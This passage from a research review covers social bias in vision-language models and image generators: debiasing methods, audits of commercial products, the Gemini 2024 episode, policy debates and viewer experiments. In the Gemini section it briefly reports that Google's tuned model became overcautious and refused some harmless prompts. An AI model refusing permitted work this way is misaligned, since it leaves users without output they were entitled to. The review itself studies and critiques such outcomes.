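Matching the text to the image helped only slightly, and all five improvements are within the margins of error. Neutral wording did better, partly because the measure never penalises it. Qwen2.5-VL's near-perfect score means that it almost stopped stating the wrong gender, not that it learned to recognise gender. In another test in the same paper, LLaVA improved much more, from 6.89 to 3.80, but the paper does not explain why the results differ.

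Neutral wording can also reduce errors for one group before the other. At a strength of 10, PaliGemma described women as men in 39 images, down from 284, but still described men as women in 402, down from 411. Both errors became rare only at a strength of 100.

The correction had its largest effect on a question about occupation. When Jung and colleagues asked LLaVA whether a person was a doctor or a nurse, it called 94% of the female doctors nurses before the correction and 21% after it. For this test, however, they trained the image classifier to tell doctors from nurses, so the classifier supplied the answer. The result still suggests that LLaVA's image embeddings already contained enough information to recognise the doctors, and that the language model failed to use it.

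The method also narrowed differences between responses to matched images. When asked for five keywords about "people like the person in this image", PaliGemma gave some groups more toxic words than others. The average gap in toxicity score fell from 6.08 to 4.48 when the method steered the model away from toxic words, and to 3.81 with the neutral version. Generating text took 1.2% longer.

### Removing a direction while the model runs

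Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, remove a direction from a model's activations. To find the direction for race, they average the activations over 256 images while asking the model about the person's race, then subtract the average for requests that don't involve protected attributes. During later requests, they use orthogonal projection to remove the component along this direction at every layer of the language model.

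A second version does not need a set of example images. It slightly changes the vectors of the user's image to make words about race more probable, then uses the resulting change in activations as the direction. This version requires an extra gradient calculation for each image and had little effect on LLaVA.

The researchers tested both versions of the correction on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2, with prompts that asked for descriptions, stories or keywords. Some of the images came from SocialCounterfactuals, a collection of artificial images in which, for example, the same doctor appears with different races and genders. GPT-4o counted how many times the models mentioned each trait. The table shows these counts per 1,000 responses, before and after the first version was applied.

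| Trait and images | LLaVA: before | LLaVA: after | Llama: before | Llama: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, SocialCounterfactuals | 235 | 46 | 437 | 194 |
| Body type, SocialCounterfactuals | 329 | 158 | 259 | 121 |
| Age, SocialCounterfactuals | 771 | 365 | 869 | 893 |
| Gender, SocialCounterfactuals | 1,103 | 842 | 1,641 | 1,564 |
| Race, FACET | 21 | 1 | 136 | 24 |
| Gender, FACET | 1,095 | 949 | 2,169 | 2,800 |

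Ratzlaff and colleagues report an overall reduction of 29%. Mentions of race fell sharply, but mentions of gender fell much less and sometimes rose. For Llama on FACET, mentions of gender rose when GPT-4o counted them but fell from 329 to 120 when counted with word lists. GPT-4o also counted pronouns such as "he", which may explain part of the disagreement.

Fewer mentions are not always an improvement, and unlike BioPro, this method does not try to keep traits that are clearly visible. The differences in tone between racial groups are closer to what most people mean by bias. With the correction, the largest gap between groups in negative responses per 1,000 fell from 20 to 14 for LLaVA and from 41 to 29 for Llama.

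The correction also affected details unrelated to protected attributes. On SocialCounterfactuals, LLaVA named the person's occupation 13 to 30% less often. GPT-4o rated the descriptions as accurate as before, but it mostly flagged details that weren't in the image, so it could easily miss omissions. The supplement to a later version of the study reports that the corrected LLaVA did no worse when asked directly for the occupation, so the model could apparently still recognise occupations but was less likely to mention them.

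### Suppressing demographic features

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to remove something narrower than a whole direction. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, attached one to the last layer of a model's image encoder, text encoder or both. For images, they trained it on faces without using labels, then used labels to find features that were active for nearly all members of one group and for no other group. Their method, DebiasLens, sets the strongest such feature for each group to zero and mixes the result into the original embedding v:

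v′ = 0.6 · v̂ + 0.4 · v,

where v̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction without those features.

In image searches for occupations, correcting CLIP's text encoder changed the average split between men and women from about 70/30 to 59/41, close to SANER's 58/42. An and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 questions about people's skills, occupations and character, and counted those the models answered "yes" at significantly different rates for men and women. For LLaVA, correction reduced the share of such questions from 62% to 50%, with no loss on a general test of ability. Using only the reconstruction, without mixing in the original embedding, reduced the share to 41% but lowered the ability score from 1,440 to 1,152. InternVL2's reasoning score fell by about 11% even with the usual mix.

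A control experiment casts doubt on the role of the gender features. With CLIP's image encoder, turning off the gender features reduced a measure of gender skew from 18.8 to 13.9, but turning off random features reduced it almost as far, to 14.1. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder. The age and race features did have specific effects. Turning off the age features reduced age skew to 83.2, compared with 95.8 for random features.

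The control tested CLIP but not the models that write answers. In those models, a blurrier embedding could also make answers depend less on the image, which would shrink the differences between answers about men and women without making the model fairer. The loss of ability when the correction is applied at full strength fits this explanation.

### Training on counter-stereotypes

In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed the models' weights. They generated CMSC, a training set of 60,000 images covering 18 concepts such as "compassionate", "career" and "good student". Each concept appears with people of different genders, races and ages. The SocialCounterfactuals dataset has almost three times as many images but covers only occupations.

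Fine-tuning on CMSC reportedly reduced bias in LLaVA-7B by 64%, compared with 30% for SocialCounterfactuals. Both figures come from ordinary fine-tuning, so they show the benefit of the new images, not of counter-stereotype training.

Counter-stereotype training adds more weight to the cases a model tends to overlook. For each group and concept, the researchers calculate

skew = log(share of the group among images the model gives the label / actual share),

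and multiply the training loss for an image by e^(−skew). Suppose half the nurses in the collection are women, but women make up 80% of the people the model calls nurses. An image of a female nurse then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and one of a male nurse gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The method also shows the model overlooked cases more often. If an image belongs to several groups, the one with the largest skew sets its weight.

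The table converts the results on FairFace, a separate collection of faces, to percentages. Each shows how often the most overlooked group received a label relative to its fair share, averaged over the labels.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning on CMSC | Counter-stereotype training on CMSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 6% | 36% | 42% |
| LLaVA-13B | 3% | 27% | 49% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 20% | 25% | 46% |
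| Bunny-8B | 32% | 37% | 41% |

Counter-stereotype training improved all four models. It outperformed ordinary fine-tuning most on LLaVA-13B and Qwen-VL, by more than 20 percentage points each, but the most overlooked group still received a label less than half as often as it should. Scores on three general tests of visual question answering fell by at most about half a point, and some rose.

The question used to measure bias is a weakness of the study. The models had to choose which label fitted a person "based on the race, gender, and age of the face", even though a good answer would often be that a face doesn't reveal whether someone is compassionate or a good student. The results show that the trained models spread their labels more evenly, but they don't show whether the models would write fairer descriptions when nobody asks them to judge a face.

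Using a larger model is not a substitute for correction. Cheng and colleagues found that LLaVA-13B was no less biased than LLaVA-7B overall before training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy gap between groups on CelebA was 5.9 points for the smallest version of LLaVA-1.6 and 20.8 points for the largest. For Gemma 3, the gap fell from 13.6 points in the smallest version to 4.5 in the largest.

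### Fairness from layer to layer

A correction inside the model also has to be made at a suitable layer. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which gender does a better job as a pilot, and counted answers such as "both" or "equal" as fair. To track fairness from layer to layer, they passed activations from earlier layers directly to the final one and recorded the answer.

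They report that fairness peaks in intermediate layers, but their plots show only the last ten layers. In those layers, every model gave its fairest answers before the last one, where fairness dropped suddenly. This supports a loss of fairness at the end of the network, not a peak in the middle. Answers may also change because the final layer receives activations in a form it doesn't normally process, and this could be mistaken for a change in fairness.

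Other trials give some reason to intervene nearer the middle. Ratzlaff and colleagues report in their supplement that directions from a layer near the middle worked best, though they didn't fully evaluate every layer. *FairLLaVA* trains a model to remove demographic information from its activations. Its gender gap in a score for clinical content was 0.47 when it used a middle layer and 0.97 when it used the last. The overall score was slightly lower with the middle layer, at 28.5 compared with 29.7.

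Lan and colleagues' own correction removes the average activation behind biased answers and strengthens the one behind fair answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the share of fair answers about gender rose from 75% to 86% on one dataset, while accuracy on general visual questions fell from 80.1% to 80.0%. The printed formula can't be the whole method, because it projects each activation onto a single vector, which would erase nearly all the model's other information about the question.

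They also found that even when models answered "equal", they could give "male" and "female" quite different probabilities. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average imbalance was equivalent to a split of about 74/26 before the correction and 62/38 after. A program that uses these probabilities instead of the written answer could therefore still pick up the bias.

### Correcting the words or the activations

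Jung and colleagues argue against editing representations because it may remove information that a model needs, for example to answer a question about the gender of the person in a photograph. They also point out that correcting a system's activations does not stop it from retrieving biased text from outside sources. Adjusting the output could catch such text, but they did not test this.

Jung and colleagues' evidence that correction makes models lose the ability to recognise gender is weaker than their argument for it. They asked models to name the gender of people in FACET photographs after different corrections. Adjusting the logits left LLaVA's accuracy at 87.0%. DeAR, an earlier method that tries to hide gender in image embeddings, lowered accuracy for women by 2.2 points but raised it for men by 1.6, so overall accuracy rose to 87.6%. CLIP-clip, which removes parts of the embeddings,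 had a similar effect on PaliGemma. Jung and colleagues report the worse of the two genders' results as the loss. These models had clearly not lost the ability to recognise gender, although the unequal change is a real problem for fairness.

An and colleagues argue the opposite, that correcting only a model's outputs leaves the source of the bias in place. Changing the logits doesn't change the embeddings, so it can't affect a search engine that ranks photographs by them. Such a search engine might inherit the bias seen with the florists and preschool teachers, whose images had mostly female neighbours even though the answers were male.

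A correction to activations affects other systems only if it is made before they read the embeddings. Ratzlaff and colleagues edit the language model, which processes the image after the vision encoder has finished, so their method would not help a search engine that uses the encoder's embeddings. DebiasLens changes the encoder's output, so it can affect both search results and written answers.

DebiasLens also shows that a correction can make search results more balanced without removing gender information from the image embeddings. A classifier could identify gender from 95.9% of the original embeddings and 95.2% of the corrected ones. This is reassuring for anyone who needs accurate descriptions, although An and colleagues did not ask the corrected models to name a visible gender. But if another company trains a ranking system on the corrected embeddings, that system could learn to use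 gender again.

None of these trials fully compares the two approaches. Jung and colleagues left out Ratzlaff and colleagues' method because they lacked the computing power to calculate its gradients, but the version of that method based on example images doesn't need gradients while the model runs. A fair comparison would apply both corrections to the same model and test its captions, its answers about visible traits and the search results from its embeddings.

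## Deployed products and the people who see their images

Reading or changing a model's activations requires its weights, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney don't publish for their image generators. Outsiders can only send prompts and analyze the images they get, so almost all the evidence on commercial products comes from output audits.

Auditors don't fully control the prompt either. Many products place a language model between the user and the generator. The language model follows a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer adds to every request, and may expand "a doctor" into a paragraph about clothing, lighting and sometimes gender. A skewed image could come from the generator or from the added words. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports on 8,700 images of politicians that researchers made with three generators,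 and concludes that most providers try to correct the worst biases but hide from users how they do it.

### System prompts and rewriting

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studied this hidden stage in two open models that use a language model to process the prompt, SANA and Qwen-Image, and compared them with four Stable Diffusion and FLUX models that use older text encoders. The 1,024 prompts came in four equal groups: occupations alone, occupations with a demographic trait, occupations with a trait and some context, and longer versions written by a language model. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and scored them for gender, age, ethnicity and body type, leaving out any trait the prompt named.

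Of the six generators, SANA and Qwen-Image produced the most skewed images overall. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because the generators also differ in training data and design.

Park and colleagues call system prompts a primary driver of the bias. When they removed the system prompt, 27% of the occupations the language model had associated with men became neutral, as did 36% of those it had associated with women. But the images barely changed. The table shows the fairness discrepancy, rescaled so that 1 means only one group appears.

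| Model | System prompt | Gender | Average of four traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA | Default | 0.906 | 0.876 |
| SANA | None | 0.916 | 0.867 |
| SANA | FairPro | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| Qwen-Image | Default | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image | None | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-Image | FairPro | 0.816 | 0.844 |

The default system prompt therefore explains very little of the skew in these images, even though it affects the text representations.

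Park and colleagues propose a correction called FairPro, which prompts the generator's own language model to identify stereotypes a request might evoke and then write a new system prompt for that request. For "An accountant", the new prompt called for various genders, ages and ethnic backgrounds. If gender is treated as two groups, Qwen-Image's scores correspond to a change from a 96/4 split to 91/9, and SANA's to a change from 95/5 to 89/11. Both models improved, but their images remain heavily skewed.

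Adding the same instruction to be fair to every request made both models slightly worse, possibly because it didn't identify the stereotype each prompt evoked. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), giving a correction method that stereotype improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points. The gain was at most 2.9 points when the method had to look up the stereotype itself.

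Rewriting prompts can also add bias. Park and colleagues found that their rewriter sometimes inserted demographic details that nobody had requested. Qwen-Image's average score rose from 0.859 for bare occupations to 0.940 for the rewritten versions. SANA's fell from 0.857 to 0.848, so the paper's general finding that rewriting amplifies bias doesn't hold for SANA.

### Three platforms in 2025

For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 portraits with three popular platforms in March and April 2025. They did this in two rounds four weeks apart to avoid mistaking a brief fluctuation for a stable pattern. The table shows the share of women in portraits from prompts that did not name a gender. Each figure is based on 64 images.

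| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48% | 88% | 84% |
| "warm person" | 45% | 81% | 88% |
| "competent person" | 28% | 0% | 42% |

Weinmann and colleagues had expected most images of a "person" to show men. They suggest that women may have outnumbered men because of providers' efforts to reduce bias, and mention that OpenAI has announced such efforts. But OpenAI's DALL·E was the one platform with a roughly even split, so this explanation doesn't fit the results well.

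They also compared how the platforms depicted men and women when the prompt named the gender. On average, men's faces filled more of the picture (13% of its area, compared with 10% for women's), and women tilted their heads more (7.7 degrees, compared with 5.6 for men). The difference in face size didn't appear in Stable Diffusion, and the difference in head tilt didn't appear in Midjourney. Everyone in DALL·E's images smiled, and almost nobody in Midjourney's did. Among the people who smiled, women smiled more broadly.

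### Generators in use in 2026

In January 2026, two newer products had opposite gender defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four neutral prompts, 400 times each. Google's model drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. Wording had a large effect on OpenAI's model, which drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone".

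A classifier labelled about 96% of the people in each model's images as White. It labelled none of the 1,600 people in Google's images as Black, although their skin was darker on average than in OpenAI's images. Some of the measured difference in skin tone may come from blush and warm lighting, which Balestri noticed mostly on women.

Later audits tested newer models on more varied scenes. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models on scenes such as a person in crisis with bystanders. Bias scores ranged from 17.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.1 for an open version of Qwen-Image. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested four OpenAI and Google models, including GPT Image 2. It found higher rates of biased output for a Korean set of questions than for an English one, and higher rates in storyboards and comics than in photographs. Audits that use only portraits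 may therefore underestimate bias in other kinds of pictures.

Dai and colleagues had a vision-language model rate how stereotyped each product's images were, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) averaged 3.2. These scores don't show how often the products stereotype people in ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues chose the 1,831 neutral prompts that had produced stereotypes in Qwen-Image. Gemini also returned no image for 21% of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion or professions, so its average doesn't cover those requests.

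A company's result in one audit may not carry over to another. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, 52% of the hospital executives pictured by Google's Imagen were White, compared with 95% for DALL-E. But in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared images for 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames with public demographic data, and found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than two open models did.

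Products also tend to make people look more attractive than they are in reality. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. When 550 US adults rated a sample of faces, those from all 23 generators with enough ratings scored 0.3 to 2.1 points higher than photographs of real people on a seven-point attractiveness scale.

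Automated measures also scored the generated White faces above the generated Black ones. The measures may favour White faces, but this can't explain the whole gap, because on one measure the difference was 0.61 standard deviations among generated faces and 0.23 among photographs. Tuning on reward models that score attractive faces higher could have contributed to the gap, although an audit of finished products can't show that it did.

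### Gemini and the US order on "woke AI"

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app posted its images of historical figures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the app's ability to generate images of people, and on 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it has users around the world, who may want to see that range when they ask for football players, for example. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

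Raghavan wrote that people who ask for a particular group or historical setting should get an accurate picture of it. This is the problem of selective correction again. He refers only to "tuning", so his account doesn't establish whether Google had changed the model's weights, added instructions to the prompts or both.

The episode later influenced US policy. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: truthfulness, which includes historical accuracy, and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.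 The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology.

A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which would give agencies some information that outside auditors lack. The order doesn't specify who should appear when someone asks for "a doctor". It restricts deliberate interventions, so a product that draws mostly White people because of its training data may not violate it. The order also defines language models by their ability to write answers, so it may not cover separate image generators.

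### Who should choose the target

When a user doesn't specify which groups should appear in an image, someone has to decide. Park and colleagues argue against leaving this to users, who rarely name demographic traits and may not know that the model is skewed. A developer can change the default for everyone at once, but this carries a risk. In the Gemini episode, one company's mistake affected users everywhere, and they couldn't see the rule behind it.

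Outsiders could check the target more easily if it were based on public statistics. LawNext (2026) describes an audit that used such statistics to judge four AI video generators. The tools showed CEOs as men 89% of the time, and the share of women in high-paying jobs was 8.7 percentage points lower in the videos than in reality. The usual objection is that matching the workforce reproduces its inequalities. A product with users around the world would also need a rule for choosing which country's statistics to use, and many prompts, such as "a friendly person", have no relevant statistics.

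The order reflects another position, that public authorities should set limits, at least for what the government buys. People who agree with it consider demographic adjustments a distortion that a buyer should be able to refuse, particularly when they make depictions of history inaccurate. Those who favour correction reply that the training data already favours some groups, so leaving the output alone is also a choice. A law could require companies to disclose their adjustments without deciding whether those adjustments are justified.

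Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting users set the target share of each group in the generated images. Users can choose equal shares, real-world statistics for a country or the world, or a custom distribution. If they choose statistics, GPT-4o looks up the shares and returns them with sources and a confidence score. The program then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among these prompts in the chosen proportions. It also records the target, so anyone with the record can compare the images with it.

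When GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types. Nizam and Davis also use equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime", because arrest records partly reflect policing.

The test covered 30 occupations, with 50 images generated for each with and without a target of equal shares. In a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion, the share of people with the two darkest skin types in high-status jobs rose from under 2% to 30% with the target. The average squared distance from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin fell from 0.129 to 0.030, equivalent to fairness discrepancies of about 0.36 and 0.17. For DALL-E 2, the only closed model in the test, the average squared distance fell from 0.029 to 0.007.

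The prompts named racial groups, but the measurements covered skin tone. The results therefore show that users can shift the output, but not that requesting US racial proportions would produce them. In a stress test with a target of 80% Black people, 86% of the images showed the darkest skin type. Users could also choose an exclusionary target, even one that removes a group entirely. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this risk and claim only that their system makes the choice visible.

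Users' control over images also depends on whether the generator follows their requests. Dai and colleagues tested Qwen-Image on scenes where all three images from a neutral prompt had shown a stereotype. The model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. When they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every image showed a man. They did not run this test on the commercial products.

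Even when a product lets users set a target, many will type "a doctor" without setting one. User control can therefore limit the developer's influence, but the developer still has to choose a default.

### Experiments on viewers

Meeting any of these targets may not benefit the people who see the images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 US participants, of whom 423 finished. Participants in two groups each searched Google for 22 of 54 occupations. One group uploaded written descriptions from Google News, and the other uploaded pictures from Google Images. A control group searched for unrelated things. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

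Searching for images led to stronger gender associations in participants' ratings than searching for text. One likely reason is that an article can describe a job without mentioning gender, whereas a photograph of a worker usually shows the worker's gender. The participants gave these ratings immediately and had chosen the pictures themselves. The pictures came from a search engine, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI-generated images.

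*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports a preregistered survey experiment on how generated faces affect viewers. Seeing an inclusive set of faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, while seeing a non-inclusive set increased them. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no difference. This is the most direct evidence here that a more balanced set of images can help viewers, and it suggests that labelling images as AI-generated is a poor substitute for making them more balanced.

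*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) tested the effect of seeing Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Participants who saw them became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager from a group of six people. The control group saw abstract fractal patterns, so the study doesn't show what effect pictures of a balanced set of managers would have had.

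Stereotyped output can also affect which images people use. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when they had fewer stereotypical images to choose from. Being aware of the stereotypes was not enough to stop them from choosing stereotypical images that seemed harmless.

Alvero and colleagues tested how attractive generated faces affect hiring by asking 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw eight profiles with either ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces, mixed with twelve real candidates who were the same for everyone. The table shows how the groups that saw retouched or AI-generated faces judged these twelve candidates, compared with the group that saw ordinary photographs.

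| Outcome for the same real candidates | After AI-generated faces | After retouched faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced to an interview (77.4% after ordinary photographs) | 72.5% | 78.2% |
| Hireability rating | 0.15 points lower | Almost unchanged |
| Trustworthiness rating | 0.17 points lower | Almost unchanged |

The effects are small, and the evidence for two of them is borderline. Alvero and colleagues planned one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests and the same adjustment for multiple comparisons, only the result for trustworthiness would remain significant.

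The researchers had also chosen AI faces that people found especially attractive, with an average rating of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces, so typical AI output might have a weaker effect. The two sets also differed in polish and demographic composition, so attractiveness may not be the only cause. The whole study took place in one session and did not measure how long the effect lasts.

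The experiments support balancing who appears in corrected images but don't show that balance is enough. None of them varied pose or activity while keeping the number of people from each group equal, so the effect of depiction bias on viewers is untested. Correcting those numbers could also leave the faces unusually attractive, as they are in the current products.

The effect of subtle planted bias is even less certain, since Huang and colleagues did not measure whether their darker images changed anyone's attitudes. The nearest comparison is the retouched photographs in the hiring experiment, which differed only slightly from the originals and had no measurable effect. But participants saw that one mild change only eight times, in a single session. A company or an attacker could alter thousands of images over months. To test the effect of that, researchers would need to show people altered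 images repeatedly, use a matched set of unaltered images for comparison, and measure attitudes well after the exposure ended.
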